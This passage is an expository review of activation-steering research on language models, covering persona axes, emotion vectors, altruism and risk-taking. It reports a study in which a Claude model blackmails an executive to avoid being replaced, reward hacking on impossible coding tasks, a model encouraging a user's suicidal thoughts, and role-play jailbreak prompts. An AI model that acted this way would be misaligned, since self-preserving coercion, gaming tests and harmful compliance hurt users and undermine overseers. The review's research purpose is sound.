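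They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The leading direction was very similar in all three models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans lay at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant lay almost at the edge of the consultants' end, whereas on the other leading directions it was somewhere in the middle. For the steering experiments, the researchers used a simpler vector that pointed much the same way:

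Assistant Axis = mean(h, default Assistant) − mean(h, fully adopted roles)

To test how the axis affects identity, the researchers chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Unsteered models usually accepted these roles but still described themselves as language models. When Qwen was told it was a debugger and asked its name, it answered that it was Qwen. Steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steered further, it gave its name as C-17 and produced a prayer to "the god of the code". Steering with an economist prompt similarly produced a claim to have been born in São Paulo.

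Qwen was the most likely to invent a human life, Gemma more often invented nonhuman characters with names, and Llama did both about equally. At the extreme, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, poetic prose.

These identities are unlike the bridge, because the vector doesn't contain them. Steering in the same direction produced a debugger with one prompt and an economist with another, so the prompt supplied the occupation and the model made up the rest. Making a fixed set of words more likely can't easily explain that, but making certain words less likely might. If steering makes "I am a large language model" less likely, the role in the prompt becomes the next best answer, and a debugger who isn't an AI needs a human name. This explanation is worth taking seriously because a response counted as fully role-playing only if it didn't mention being an AI, so such mentions fell mostly on one side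 of the subtraction used to build the axis.

Two of their other results suggest that the axis involves more than those disclaimers. They used the axis from the finished models to steer base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. They had Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B complete openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the models described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The direction apparently represented helpful human characters at that stage, and later training added the idea of being an AI.

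The axis also affected how often the models complied with harmful requests. The researchers used 1,100 prompts that tell a model to play someone who would comply with such a request. Without steering, these succeeded between 65 and 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced the harmful responses, usually without an outright refusal. In the role of an eco-extremist, for instance, the unsteered Llama suggested vandalism and cyberattacks, while the steered one suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. An LLM judge scored harmfulness and agreed with a human rater on 91.6 per cent of a sample of 200. Steering away from the Assistant raised the rate of harmful responses only slightly, so losing the Assistant identity doesn't by itself make a model malicious.

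### Drift without steering

A model can also move along the Assistant Axis without being steered. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, and measured each reply's position on the axis. The models stayed near the Assistant when helping with coding and writing, but moved away when users sought emotional support or pressed them about AI consciousness. In one such conversation, Qwen assured a user whose family was worried, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

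Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position on the axis depends mostly on what the user has just said. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. These measurements suggest that the shift is less lasting than a gradual change into a different character would be.

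In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play a broker who dealt in inside information. The model moved away from its Assistant persona and complied with unethical requests. Questions about the broker's background kept it in the broker role, while requests for ordinary explanations brought it back toward the Assistant. After several of those requests, it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns.

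The axis also measures how far a model is from the Assistant, but not which character it has adopted. Angel and demon prompts put Qwen at a similar distance, but it gave more harmful answers as a demon. Overall, the position of a first reply correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with harmful answers to the next question.

To limit drift, the researchers introduced activation capping, which intervenes only when the stream falls below a chosen point on the axis:

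h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the stream's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the formula adds 2v, which raises the position to 5. Capping several layers at once reduced harmful responses to the role-play prompts by nearly 60 per cent, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. When the researchers replayed the troubling conversations with capping, Qwen's replies hedged about consciousness and Llama's acknowledged the user's distress. This is good evidence that the direction contributes to the behaviour, but the users were simulated, and none of the three models was a frontier model or had reasoning switched on.

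*ContextEcho* (2026) found that models can drift even in coding, which earlier work had suggested was safe. It tested 23 models from 10 organisations on the history of long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. The drift was mostly in behaviour that depends on identity and tone, so much of it may be a change in how the models talk.

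The steered model may also have started writing fiction, which would fall between taking on a new self and having a prominent topic. *Many Are My Names* (2026) identified features linked to narrative. Turning them up moved a model towards role-play characters, and turning them down moved it towards the Assistant. These results suggest that a model may distinguish the Assistant from a role partly with the same machinery it uses to distinguish the Assistant from a story. If so, Alex Carter's decade of experience might be closer to a novelist's invention than to a mistaken belief.

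### Switching "I'm just an AI" on and off

Chatbots often talk about themselves in disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) shows that these disclaimers depend heavily on the chat template, the formatting that marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Maczan asked eight small chat models the same questions about themselves with and without the template, leaving the weights unchanged, and an LLM judge checked the answers. With the template, the models disclaimed in 53 per cent of replies and claimed feelings or experiences in 1 per cent. Without it, the figures were 36 and 15 per cent.

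Maczan then built a disclaimer vector for three of the models, using the same difference of averages as for a persona vector. Adding the vector without the template brought disclaimers back to the template's level or above it:

| Model | No template | No template, vector added | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% |

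With the template in place, subtracting the vector reduced disclaimers from 52 to 25 per cent in Llama and by 10 points in each of the other models. The random-direction control had little effect in Llama and Gemma. In Qwen, a random vector of the same size lowered disclaimers by 25 points, more than subtracting the real vector did. The reduction in Qwen is therefore weak evidence for an effect specific to the real vector, but the increase from adding that vector is still convincing because the random vector lowered disclaimers.

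The vector reproduces only part of the template's effect. Subtracting it mostly left claims of experience unchanged, and the direction for those claims was largely separate. A model that stops saying "I'm just an AI" has therefore not necessarily started to describe itself as a being with feelings. The judge agreed perfectly with a human about which replies contained disclaimers, which Maczan attributes to their obvious wording. The experiment therefore measures the model's manner of speaking very well, but its results could occur without any change in the model's information about itself.

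### What the answer can prove

The self-model reading assumes that the model had a settled account of itself for steering to change. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It reports that an unsteered OLMo chat model gave three incompatible accounts of itself depending on how the request was framed. In one framing, it called itself an AI language model without human consciousness. When asked for its own diary entry, it described a human day, and only 1 of 25 entries contained AI vocabulary. When asked for the diary of a fictional AI, it wrote about an AI in 12 of 25 entries. The paper argues that a system with a self-model should know which descriptions are its own. Other models may be steadier, but a steered model's answer shows little until someone has checked how much the unsteered model's answers vary.

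A changed answer to "who are you?" shows that steering reached the model's self-report, at one strength and in one format. It can't show that the model now believes something different about itself, still less that it will act accordingly, which would require comparing questionnaire answers with behaviour. For Golden Gate Claude, the published conversations better fit the reading that steering changed the topic, since the bridge took over answers about pelicans and pretzels as readily as answers about Claude. The Assistant Axis gives stronger evidence that steering changed a role, because of the advice the steered models gave rather than what they called themselves.

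## Does steering change decisions and reasoning, or only the wording?

Some steering results are hard to explain as extra vocabulary. The simplest involve computer code, where an answer is either right or wrong. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function. They then asked the model for the output of a function that multiplies its two inputs, called with 1 and 2. The model normally answered 2. With the addition feature clamped to five times its maximum value, it answered 3 and said that the function returned the sum of its inputs.

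Making words like "sum" more likely would not by itself produce a 3. The model also gave the number before the explanation, so the explanation could not have led it to add. The example uses only one pair of numbers, and testing other pairs would help to rule out the possibility that steering simply made the numeral 3 more likely. Still, the natural reading is that the model carried out the wrong operation.

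Another feature was active on many kinds of coding error, including division by zero and the misspelled variable name "rihgt", but not when the same misspelling appeared in an English sentence. When the researchers clamped this feature to three times its maximum on correct code, the model invented an error message. When they clamped it to a strongly negative value on code that contained the misspelling, the model gave the result the program would have produced without the mistake. After a small change to the prompt, it rewrote the code without the bug.

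The results for the error feature are somewhat weaker evidence. After a line of code runs, the screen shows either a result or an error message, and Python error messages begin with "Traceback". Raising or lowering the score of that one word might be enough to switch between the two. No such shortcut is obvious for the addition feature, where the model had to produce a different number.

### Changing a state or pushing an answer

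Even a wrong sum can have two causes. Steering may change something the model then computes from, such as its record of which operation a function performs, or it may push the later layers towards a particular answer. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) presents a way to tell these causes apart.

The researchers fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then altered a model's internal record of one state without changing the written token. If the model computes from this record, it should apply the next move to the altered state. The main model did so in 80 per cent of cases in one version of the task and 91 per cent in the other, compared with about 2 per cent after random edits. When the researchers swapped the next move for a different one, the answer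 changed to match, which would not happen if the edit only pushed the model towards a fixed answer.

Ordinary steering vectors looked different. Shih and colleagues chose two cases in which steering worked well: a vector that made a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense and one that made a Llama model translate English into Spanish. Each vector was supposed to make up for scrambled examples in the prompt. The vectors did not seem to do this by recreating the activations that correct examples would have caused. Copying in those activations only at the steered layer produced less than 2 per cent of the effect of copying them in at every layer from there on. The steering vectors did no better when shrunk to the size of the natural difference between activations from correct and scrambled examples. At their working strength, the vectors were 77 times that size in Qwen and 26 times in Llama,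 and they produced 54 and 82 per cent of the full effect, respectively.

Steering can therefore produce the right answer without putting the layer into anything like its usual state. In Qwen, several other vectors of the same size worked at least as well as the intended one, though a random vector was weaker. The result may not hold for character traits, because these vectors were for language tasks and the natural state might be spread over several layers or tokens. But it does mean that a larger gift in the dictator game doesn't show that the steered model is in the state it is in when it gives generously without steering.

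### Emotion vectors and preferences

Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved from calculations to preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues built each emotion vector from about 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics. They ignored the first 49 tokens of each story because the emotion might not have appeared by then. The projections onto the output matrix showed that the vectors make emotional words more likely, so the question is whether they do anything else.

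The researchers first had the unsteered model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. They presented every pair in both orders and compared the model's scores for the letters A and B. They used the choices to calculate an Elo rating for each activity, as chess organisations do for players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

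They then steered half of the activities by adding an emotion vector, scaled to half the average length of the residual stream, to the tokens that described them. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would win about 77 per cent of the time after "blissful" steering and 15 per cent after "hostile" steering. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated strongly (0.85) with how well the vector's activity without steering had predicted the model's preferences.

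Emotional vocabulary can't explain this, because the answer was a single letter and each activity appeared under both letters. The researchers also didn't add the vector at the position where the model answered, so it could affect the answer only through the attention heads of later layers, not by the direct route described earlier.

It is less clear that steering changed the model's character. The vector acted only on the descriptions of certain activities, so the model may have appraised those activities differently while its general preferences stayed the same. A test for a change in character could leave the descriptions unsteered and steer the model as it answers. The model also never carried out any of the activities, and its preferences were, in the study's words, self-reported.

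### Blackmail and cheating

Two other experiments in the study tested what the model did. In the first, Sofroniew and colleagues had an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 play an email assistant at a fictional company. It read company emails showing that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In scenarios like this, the unsteered model used blackmail 22 per cent of the time. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. The released version rarely blackmails anyone.

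Other emotions had more specific effects. Moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because it made the model less hesitant. If the vectors had only disrupted the model's training against blackmail, the kind of misconduct probably would not have depended on the emotion. The change at high strength also fits Hewitt's point that a longer vector does not necessarily produce more of the same effect.

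When the researchers steered away from "calm", both the model's wording and its behaviour changed. One reply included, "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." We can't tell from such a reply whether the wording or the behaviour changed first, because a model that has written that sentence is likely to continue consistently with it.

The second experiment better separates a change in decisions from a change in wording. The researchers gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. One task required a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. All the tests happened to share a mathematical property, so the model could pass them with a shortcut that would fail on other lists. Steering with "desperate" made such shortcuts, known as reward hacking, more common, and steering with "calm" made them less common.

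Steering away from "calm" led the model to cheat with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and to ask openly whether cheating was the point of the exercise. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, but in some cases the model cheated while reasoning calmly and methodically, with no visible sign of emotion in the text.

This is the reverse of lexical insertion, in which only the wording changes. An LLM judge asked how desperate these replies sounded would presumably have given them low scores. Tone ratings can therefore miss a real change in behaviour, as well as suggest one that isn't there.

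The composed replies show that the vocabulary of desperation isn't responsible for the cheating, but the vector might also favour unemotional words that lead towards it, such as "shortcut". One ordinary word can greatly change an answer, as the "To" that improved Qwen's mathematics showed. Comparing the vector with a word bias would test whether such words explain the cheating.

### A condition that comes and goes

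These vectors changed decisions, but the result doesn't seem to be a character trait. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of persistent neural activity representing an emotional state of the Assistant. In the summing task, activity along the "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the shortcut passed the tests. In the blackmail scenario, the activity returned to normal when the model went back to writing routine emails.

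The activity also distinguishes the user's emotions from those of the coming reply. The researchers wrote eight messages that called for a reply with a different emotional tone, such as a user's cheerful plan to drive through the night without sleep. Activity just before the model's reply predicted the reply's emotions much better than activity at the end of the user's message did (correlations of 0.87 and 0.59).

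Earlier events can still affect later activations. In one pair of prompts, a user said that a ten-year marriage had been going either "really good" or "really hard" lately, then described an anniversary party in identical words. In later layers, the two prompts still differed somewhat along the "happy" vector during the party description, and they differed strongly just before the reply. The model's attention heads can also retrieve information from earlier tokens, so it can track a character's emotions without keeping any one signal active throughout.

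Under constant "desperate" steering, by contrast, the signal does not fall when the tests pass. That is more like an imposed condition than a trait, much as a person may cheat when desperate without being a dishonest person.

### Altruism in six games

The altruism vector is closer to what people mean by a trait. Sun and Zhang tested it on Qwen 2.5-7B in six games, prompting the model for a decision and a brief justification in each.

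| Game | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Dictator | How much of $100 to give to a player who has no say |
| Trust | How much of $100 to send to a player who receives three times that amount and may return some |
| Ultimatum | How to split $100, knowing that both players get nothing if the other refuses |
| Overfishing | How many fish to take from a shared lake, whose stock collapses if the two players take more than 100 |
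| Prisoner's Dilemma | Whether to cooperate or defect |
| Apology | How much to pay a player who lost $100 because of the model |

In the Dictator game, the unsteered model gave $15 on average. With a steering coefficient of 3, it gave as much as $55, more than half of its money. Offers also rose in the Ultimatum and Apology games, and the model cooperated more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The justifications changed as well. In the dictator game, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per response at a coefficient of −3, 0.2 times without steering, and 0.02 times at 3. "Kind" appeared 0 times at −3, 0.02 times without steering, and 1.1 times at 3. At 3, the model no longer treated the game as a problem of maximising its payoff and instead wrote about "making a difference" to the other player.

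If steering had only inserted vocabulary, "kind" would have become more common and the gift would have stayed near $15. The altruism vector therefore passes a basic version of the decision test. But the experiment can't show that the vector affected the decision independently of the words, because a model that has just written about kindness will probably name a larger sum.

Steering away from altruism had much less effect. The model became slightly more selfish down to a coefficient of −2, but beyond that its offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum games rose again. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions, so that subtracting altruism doesn't add selfishness. The unsteered model also had little room to become more selfish, since its altruism ratings were already close to those of a model told to be selfish. Strong enough steering in any direction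 may also disrupt the decision. At extreme coefficients, the model's reasoning sometimes didn't match its choice, and it occasionally switched between English and Chinese.

### Sounding more forgiving than the choices

In the Apology game, raising the coefficient from 0 to 5 tripled the judge's altruism ratings but increased the amount the model offered by only half. The $100 cap on offers may explain some of that gap, because an offer that started above about $33 couldn't triple. A coefficient of 5 is also outside the range in which the text stayed reliably coherent. Even so, the comparison shows that altruism ratings can overstate the change in what the other player receives.

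The mismatch was more serious for forgiveness. Sun and Zhang used the same procedure to build a forgiveness vector from responses about second chances and restoring trust. They tested it in eight games, most of which involved someone who had already behaved badly. As the coefficient increased, the judge rated the model's responses as more forgiving in every game, but the model's choices became less forgiving in several of them.

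In one of these games, the other player had taken an extra $15 from a shared pool, and the model could pay $5 to make that player lose $15. In the trust game, the other player had earlier kept everything the model sent. When steered towards forgiveness, the model wrote about rebuilding confidence gradually and proposed sending a small amount, around $30, as a sign of trust. The unsteered model tended to sympathise with the other player's difficulties and point out how much both could gain from a larger investment. The cautious response contained more of the language of forgiveness, and the judge rated it as more forgiving.

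The way the researchers built the vector may help explain this. Their description of the trait refers to responses that "emphasize" second chances, and the examples came from a model following instructions about what to emphasise. Text that emphasises forgiveness also tends to discuss the wrong being forgiven and how to repair trust, so a vector made from it might well encode caution as well as warmth. The altruism vector came from the same kind of description, but text that praises generosity also favours giving money away.

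Sending $30 in the trust game may not be unforgiving. People sometimes forgive a friend but still decline to lend them money, so the game partly measures confidence in being repaid. Paying to punish someone is harder to reconcile with forgiveness, so the punishment game is better evidence of a mismatch.

These results all come from one 7-billion-parameter model, in anonymous games that it played once. GPT-4.1-mini both rated the responses and extracted the decisions from them. Sun and Zhang don't report a random-direction control.

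### Generosity or larger numbers

Sun and Zhang report dollar amounts from the Dictator, Ultimatum and Apology games, in which a more generous choice is always a larger number. Kocielnik and colleagues found that a push towards larger quantities accounted for much of one apparent preference for risk, and it might also explain the larger gifts. The Prisoner's Dilemma avoids numbers, but "cooperate" is the sort of word that an altruism vector would make more likely. The harvest in the overfishing game would be more informative, because restraint there means a smaller number.

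Sun and Zhang have some evidence that the altruism vector does not simply raise every number the model produces. They rewrote the games so that the model predicted what the other player would give, and built a separate vector for expecting altruism from others. That vector changed the predictions more than the original altruism vector did. If the original vector simply raised every number, we would not expect it to affect the model's own gifts strongly and its predictions of other people's gifts less.

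Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, examined the same concern with a different vector. Llama 3.1 8B gave away an average of 49.1 per cent of the money when told "You are a generous decision maker", and 22.1 per cent when "selfish" replaced "generous". They found learned components of the activations that consistently differed between the two prompts, and combined them into a steering vector. They read the model's choices from the probabilities of the next token, so the model could not write about kindness before choosing. This removes one of the doubts about Sun and Zhang's result.

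The vector changed the model's decisions in games other than the one that produced it. As the investor in a trust game, the unsteered model sent 16.4 per cent of its money, compared with 43.2 per cent with the vector added and 2.8 per cent with it subtracted. Zhang and colleagues also steered the model on three arithmetic puzzles, which have numerical answers but nothing to do with sharing. Its answers barely changed, which is useful evidence that the vector doesn't raise numbers everywhere. But if the model was already confident of those answers, a moderate push towards larger numbers wouldn't have shown up, just as adding 4 to the score of "bank" makes little difference where the word was already very unlikely.

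The ultimatum game result is also open to doubt. Steering towards generosity raised the smallest offer that the model would accept from the other player. This could reflect a concern for fairness, but a player who is simply generous should accept less. Steering that only pushed the model towards larger numbers would also have raised the figure.

Zhang and colleagues also compared components linked to emotional tone, which favour words such as "sad" and "exciting", with components linked to strategy. Replacing the emotional components with their values from the opposite prompt had little effect on the size of the gift, whereas replacing the strategic ones changed it substantially. Warm vocabulary therefore does not explain the change in the gift in this model. However, the strategic components favour words such as "zero", "minimal", "split" and "equal", which come close to naming the answer,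 so they may influence the answer directly.

### What a random vector does to a choice

In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered models of up to about 8 billion parameters with vectors for six emotions, built from people's descriptions of real events. The models then made choices in seven kinds of game, set in scenarios drawn from strategy games and ordinary occupations. The researchers removed emotional wording from the answer options so that a vector could not favour an option just because of its phrasing. Random-direction controls also matter a good deal in games like these.

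They measured how far each choice moved as a share of the range of possible answers, and how far it moved in the direction that research on people would predict. When Llama 3.2 3B reasoned before answering, emotion vectors moved its choices by an average of 28.3 per cent of the range, and random vectors moved them by 29.1 per cent. But emotion vectors produced an average shift of 6.7 per cent of the range in the predicted direction, compared with only 0.4 per cent for random vectors. Other models showed much the same pattern, and in the Gemma models even the emotion vectors had almost no average effect in the predicted direction.

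A changed decision is therefore weak evidence unless it changes in the intended direction. The dictator game results meet this standard better than most, because the gift rose substantially as the coefficient increased from 0 to 3, and similar increases appeared in two other games. Offers also rose under strong steering away from altruism, but that looks more like an effect that any large change to the activations might have.

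### Whether the reasoning leads to the decision

Steering may change a model's reasoning and thereby its choice, but the choice can also come first and shape the reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) studied models deciding whether to call an external tool, such as a search engine, and found signs of the decision in the activations before the models had written any reasoning. Steering along this early signal changed both the decision and the reasoning that followed. A vector of similar size for an unrelated true-or-false judgement didn't change any decisions. In cases like these, some of the reasoning may justify a choice that the model had in effect already made.

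But the reasoning sometimes does affect the decision. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B choices between a certain payment and a gamble. With a fear vector added, the model gambled less but still took account of how good the gamble was, as frightened people tend to do. Its written reasoning took on an emotional tone instead of discussing fear as a topic. Their paper, *Sparks of Rationality*, describes steering as "largely cosmetic" on many tasks when models answer without reasoning first. The effects of steering didn't always match those of human emotions. Angry people tend to give less to welfare recipients, but an anger vector made the model give more.

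Lin and colleagues likewise found that 18 of 23 models changed their choices more when they reasoned first. In the Qwen3 models, longer reasoning went along with more emotional words and larger changes in the decision. The researchers suggest that a small bias builds up as the model reasons. Emotional words may contribute to this, since each one that the vector adds becomes input for the next step. In that case, adding emotional words would be an early stage of changing the decision rather than an alternative to it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated while sounding composed, which shows that this stage isn't necessary.

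A model's choice of tools also measures its behaviour without relying on what it writes about itself. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) counted the actions of a 35-billion-parameter model that could search the web, run code or ask the user a question. Without steering, 78 per cent of its actions were questions to the user, and it never ran code. When it was steered with a vector for autonomy, questions fell to 5 per cent of its actions and running code rose to 48 per cent.

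That change goes beyond wording, but it may not be in the trait the researchers intended. The same study built vectors for five traits, and all five mainly made the model act more independently. The vectors for persistence and attitude to risk each changed autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations, but their own traits by only 0.52 and 0.40, respectively.

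## Do a steered model's descriptions of itself match what it does?

Sun and Zhang's forgiveness vector made a model sound more forgiving while some of its choices became harsher. Even without steering, a model's answers about its own character can differ from its conduct. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models persona prompts, which are instructions to take on a particular character, and compared the models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour.

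One set of prompts described an agreeable persona. The researchers measured agreeableness with a standard personality questionnaire and sycophancy with moral dilemmas that have no correct answer. They gave each model a dilemma, repeated it with a user's opposing opinion, and counted a switch to the user's side as sycophancy. Another set of prompts described a persona with strong self-control, for which the behavioural measure was a card game about risk.

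You could tell from a model's questionnaire answers whether it had a persona, but hardly from its behaviour. When a model's agreeableness score was one standard deviation higher, the odds that it had received the agreeable prompt were 37 to 81 times greater, depending on the style of prompt. When its sycophancy score was one standard deviation higher, the odds were multiplied by only 0.95 to 1.4, where 1 means the score gives no information. The self-control prompts produced a similar pattern, with multipliers of 9 to 18 for the questionnaire and 0.87 to 1.2 for risk-taking.

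The questionnaire may be partly at fault. It measures the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These traits are so broad that even in people they predict particular behaviours weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the Big Five with questions about a specific plan. A Big Five item might read "I see myself as someone who is cautious", while the specific version is about intending to flip cards carefully in this game.

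When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people. Across 11 models, the average correlation was 0.40 for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty combined, but 0.22 for the card game. Big Five scores did not predict behaviour. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a behaviour, three were statistically significant, and two of those were in the opposite direction to the one expected. On the specific questions, correlations for individual models ranged from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to do the opposite of what it had said.

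However, a model in a single conversation can see its earlier answers. The researchers found that models tended to adopt a policy after answering questions about it, without being asked to follow it. When the researchers used separate conversations, the relationship between answers and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy. It persisted for implicit bias in word associations, but in reverse, with models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias showing more of it. Persona prompts made the questionnaire answers more consistent across conversations but did not make behaviour match them.

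Another possibility is that traits devised for people don't describe how language models differ from one another. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested this with a 100-item questionnaire about five traits derived from the behaviour of language models. Human raters and LLM judges scored 2,500 open-ended responses on the same traits. Self-report matched behaviour only for verbosity.

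### The same vector in both settings

All these experiments relied on prompts. A questionnaire and a card game are very different prompts, so they may put a model in different internal states for reasons unrelated to its character. The agreement test removes part of this difference by applying the same vector in both settings.

Kocielnik and colleagues tested this in their October 2026 study of risk-taking. They gave each of four open models two games and two questionnaires in separate sessions. The models came from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families and had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

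In the Columbia Card Task, the player has 32 face-down cards and knows how many are loss cards. Every other card earns points, but turning over a loss card brings a large penalty and ends the round. The model had to give in advance the number of cards it would turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon adds money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the player loses the money. The model had to give the number of times it would pump. In both games, a larger number means more risk.

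The researchers read the probability of each possible number instead of letting the models write out their answers, then compared the total for the upper half of the range with the total for the lower half. A steered model therefore could not write about boldness first and have that text influence its choice to gamble. The balloon results are less reliable than the card results because the models put only about 4 per cent of their probability on valid answers to the balloon question.

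One questionnaire was the Big Five Inventory, which has 44 items such as "is talkative", none of which mentions risk. The researchers combined its scores into a risk-taking profile, because people who take more risks tend to be more extraverted and open and less neurotic, agreeable and conscientious. The other was DOSPERT, on which respondents rate how likely they are to do each of 30 risky things, such as bungee jumping or betting a day's income on a horse race.

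Kocielnik and colleagues built steering vectors in nine ways, which fall into four families:

- *Task instructions* (two methods) came from text about the game itself, such as an order to flip as many cards as possible or a stated intention to follow a gain-seeking strategy.
- *Own choices* (two methods) used no description of risk. The researchers ranked rounds of a game by how many cards or pumps the model would choose, then contrasted its activations in the high-ranked rounds with those in the low-ranked ones.
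- *Risk dispositions* (three methods) came from descriptions of a person who takes risks, including one who "happily bets a large sum on a single hand of cards". One of the three was a persona vector.
- *Big Five profiles* (two methods) came from descriptions of the personality type linked to risk-taking, with no mention of risk.

They built separate task-instruction and own-choice vectors for each game. For every vector, they measured the difference between adding and subtracting it under 20 conditions, which varied the steered layers, how they built the vector, and whether the model had an unrelated role such as makeup artist. They divided each difference by the standard deviation of the random vectors' effects in the same model, and an effect had to exceed 3.5 of these units to pass the control.

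### Talk without risk, and risk without talk

The table gives the median effect of each family in those units.

| Family | Games | Questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| Own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk dispositions | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The five methods based on descriptions of a person gave 40 combinations of method, model and game, and none passed the control. On the questionnaires, 31 of 40 passed. So a vector built partly from a description of someone who happily bets on a hand of cards made models describe themselves as bigger risk-takers, but it didn't make them turn more cards.

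Vectors built from the models' own choices had by far the largest effects on behaviour and passed in all 16 combinations of method, model and game, but they barely changed the questionnaire answers. Task instructions affected both behaviour and questionnaire answers, passing in 11 of 16 combinations for the games and 24 of 32 for the questionnaires.

To test whether the personality vectors were too weak, Kocielnik and colleagues steered with two methods from each of these families at up to eight times the standard strength. The average effect on behaviour stayed between 0.0 and 1.3 units, well inside the control range. At twice the standard strength, a vector built from descriptions of risk-takers even made the Qwen model more cautious in the card game.

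They also gave the models the original descriptions as prompts, which changed answers far more than steering did at the standard strength. Behaviour still typically accounted for only 15 per cent of the combined effect on games and questionnaires, compared with 51 per cent for the task instructions. This fits the earlier results with persona prompts.

Another objection is that the researchers recorded activations at different points for different vectors. They recorded those for the own-choice vectors just before the model gave a number in the game, but those for most of the personality vectors while the model read neutral text. A vector taken from the moment of decision might work better at that moment. This probably explains some of the own-choice vectors' success, but not the whole pattern, because the methods ranked in much the same order when the researchers used prompts, which involved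 no recorded activations.

The persona vector is the method most people would use, but its failure in the games is weak evidence about well-made persona vectors. Kocielnik and colleagues simplified the usual procedure. They asked 12 fixed questions, such as how the model likes to spend a free afternoon, and didn't use a judge to filter the responses. Some of the responses they kept began by saying that an AI has no personal experiences. The resulting vector raised self-reported conscientiousness along with every other Big Five trait, although risk-takers tend to be less conscientious. The other four personality methods don't have these faults, but they also failed.

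### More risk or more cards

Task instructions changed both what the models said and what they did, which made them look like the exception. But much of their effect on the games came from pushing the models towards larger numbers.

To separate this push from risk-taking, Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 "shortcut" vectors for surface features that tend to accompany risk in these experiments. One came from contrasting "Always turn over many cards" with the same instruction for few cards. Another came from contrasting an instruction to choose a large number with one to choose a small number, each placed before questions such as how many copies to print. Others captured bare numerals, the format of a rating scale, or a tendency to agree with questionnaire items. As a check, one vector contrasted turning over 12 cards with opening 12 boxes, which changed the vocabulary but not the quantity.

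They then removed these directions from the steering vectors:

v ← v − Σ (v · qᵢ) qᵢ

v is the steering vector, and the qᵢ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same space as the 12 shortcut directions. The formula subtracts the part of v that lies along each qᵢ. If v were (3, 4) and the only shortcut direction were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4).

After the removal, task-instruction vectors kept 32 per cent of their effect on behaviour (95 per cent interval, 18 to 47 per cent), while own-choice vectors kept 74 per cent. The remaining task-instruction effect did not pass the control at any strength. Averaging the vectors differently gives 14 per cent instead of 32, but does not change that conclusion.

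Most of the loss came from the quantity directions. On its own, the vector for turning many cards had a larger effect on the card game than the vector built from the full order to take maximum risks (2.9 against 1.9 on the log-odds scale). The vector for cards versus boxes had no detectable effect, so card-playing vocabulary wasn't responsible. Removing 5 per cent of a task-instruction vector's length could eliminate 59 per cent of its effect. Most of a vector's effect can therefore come from a small component that nobody intended, even if the vector points mostly in a sensible direction.

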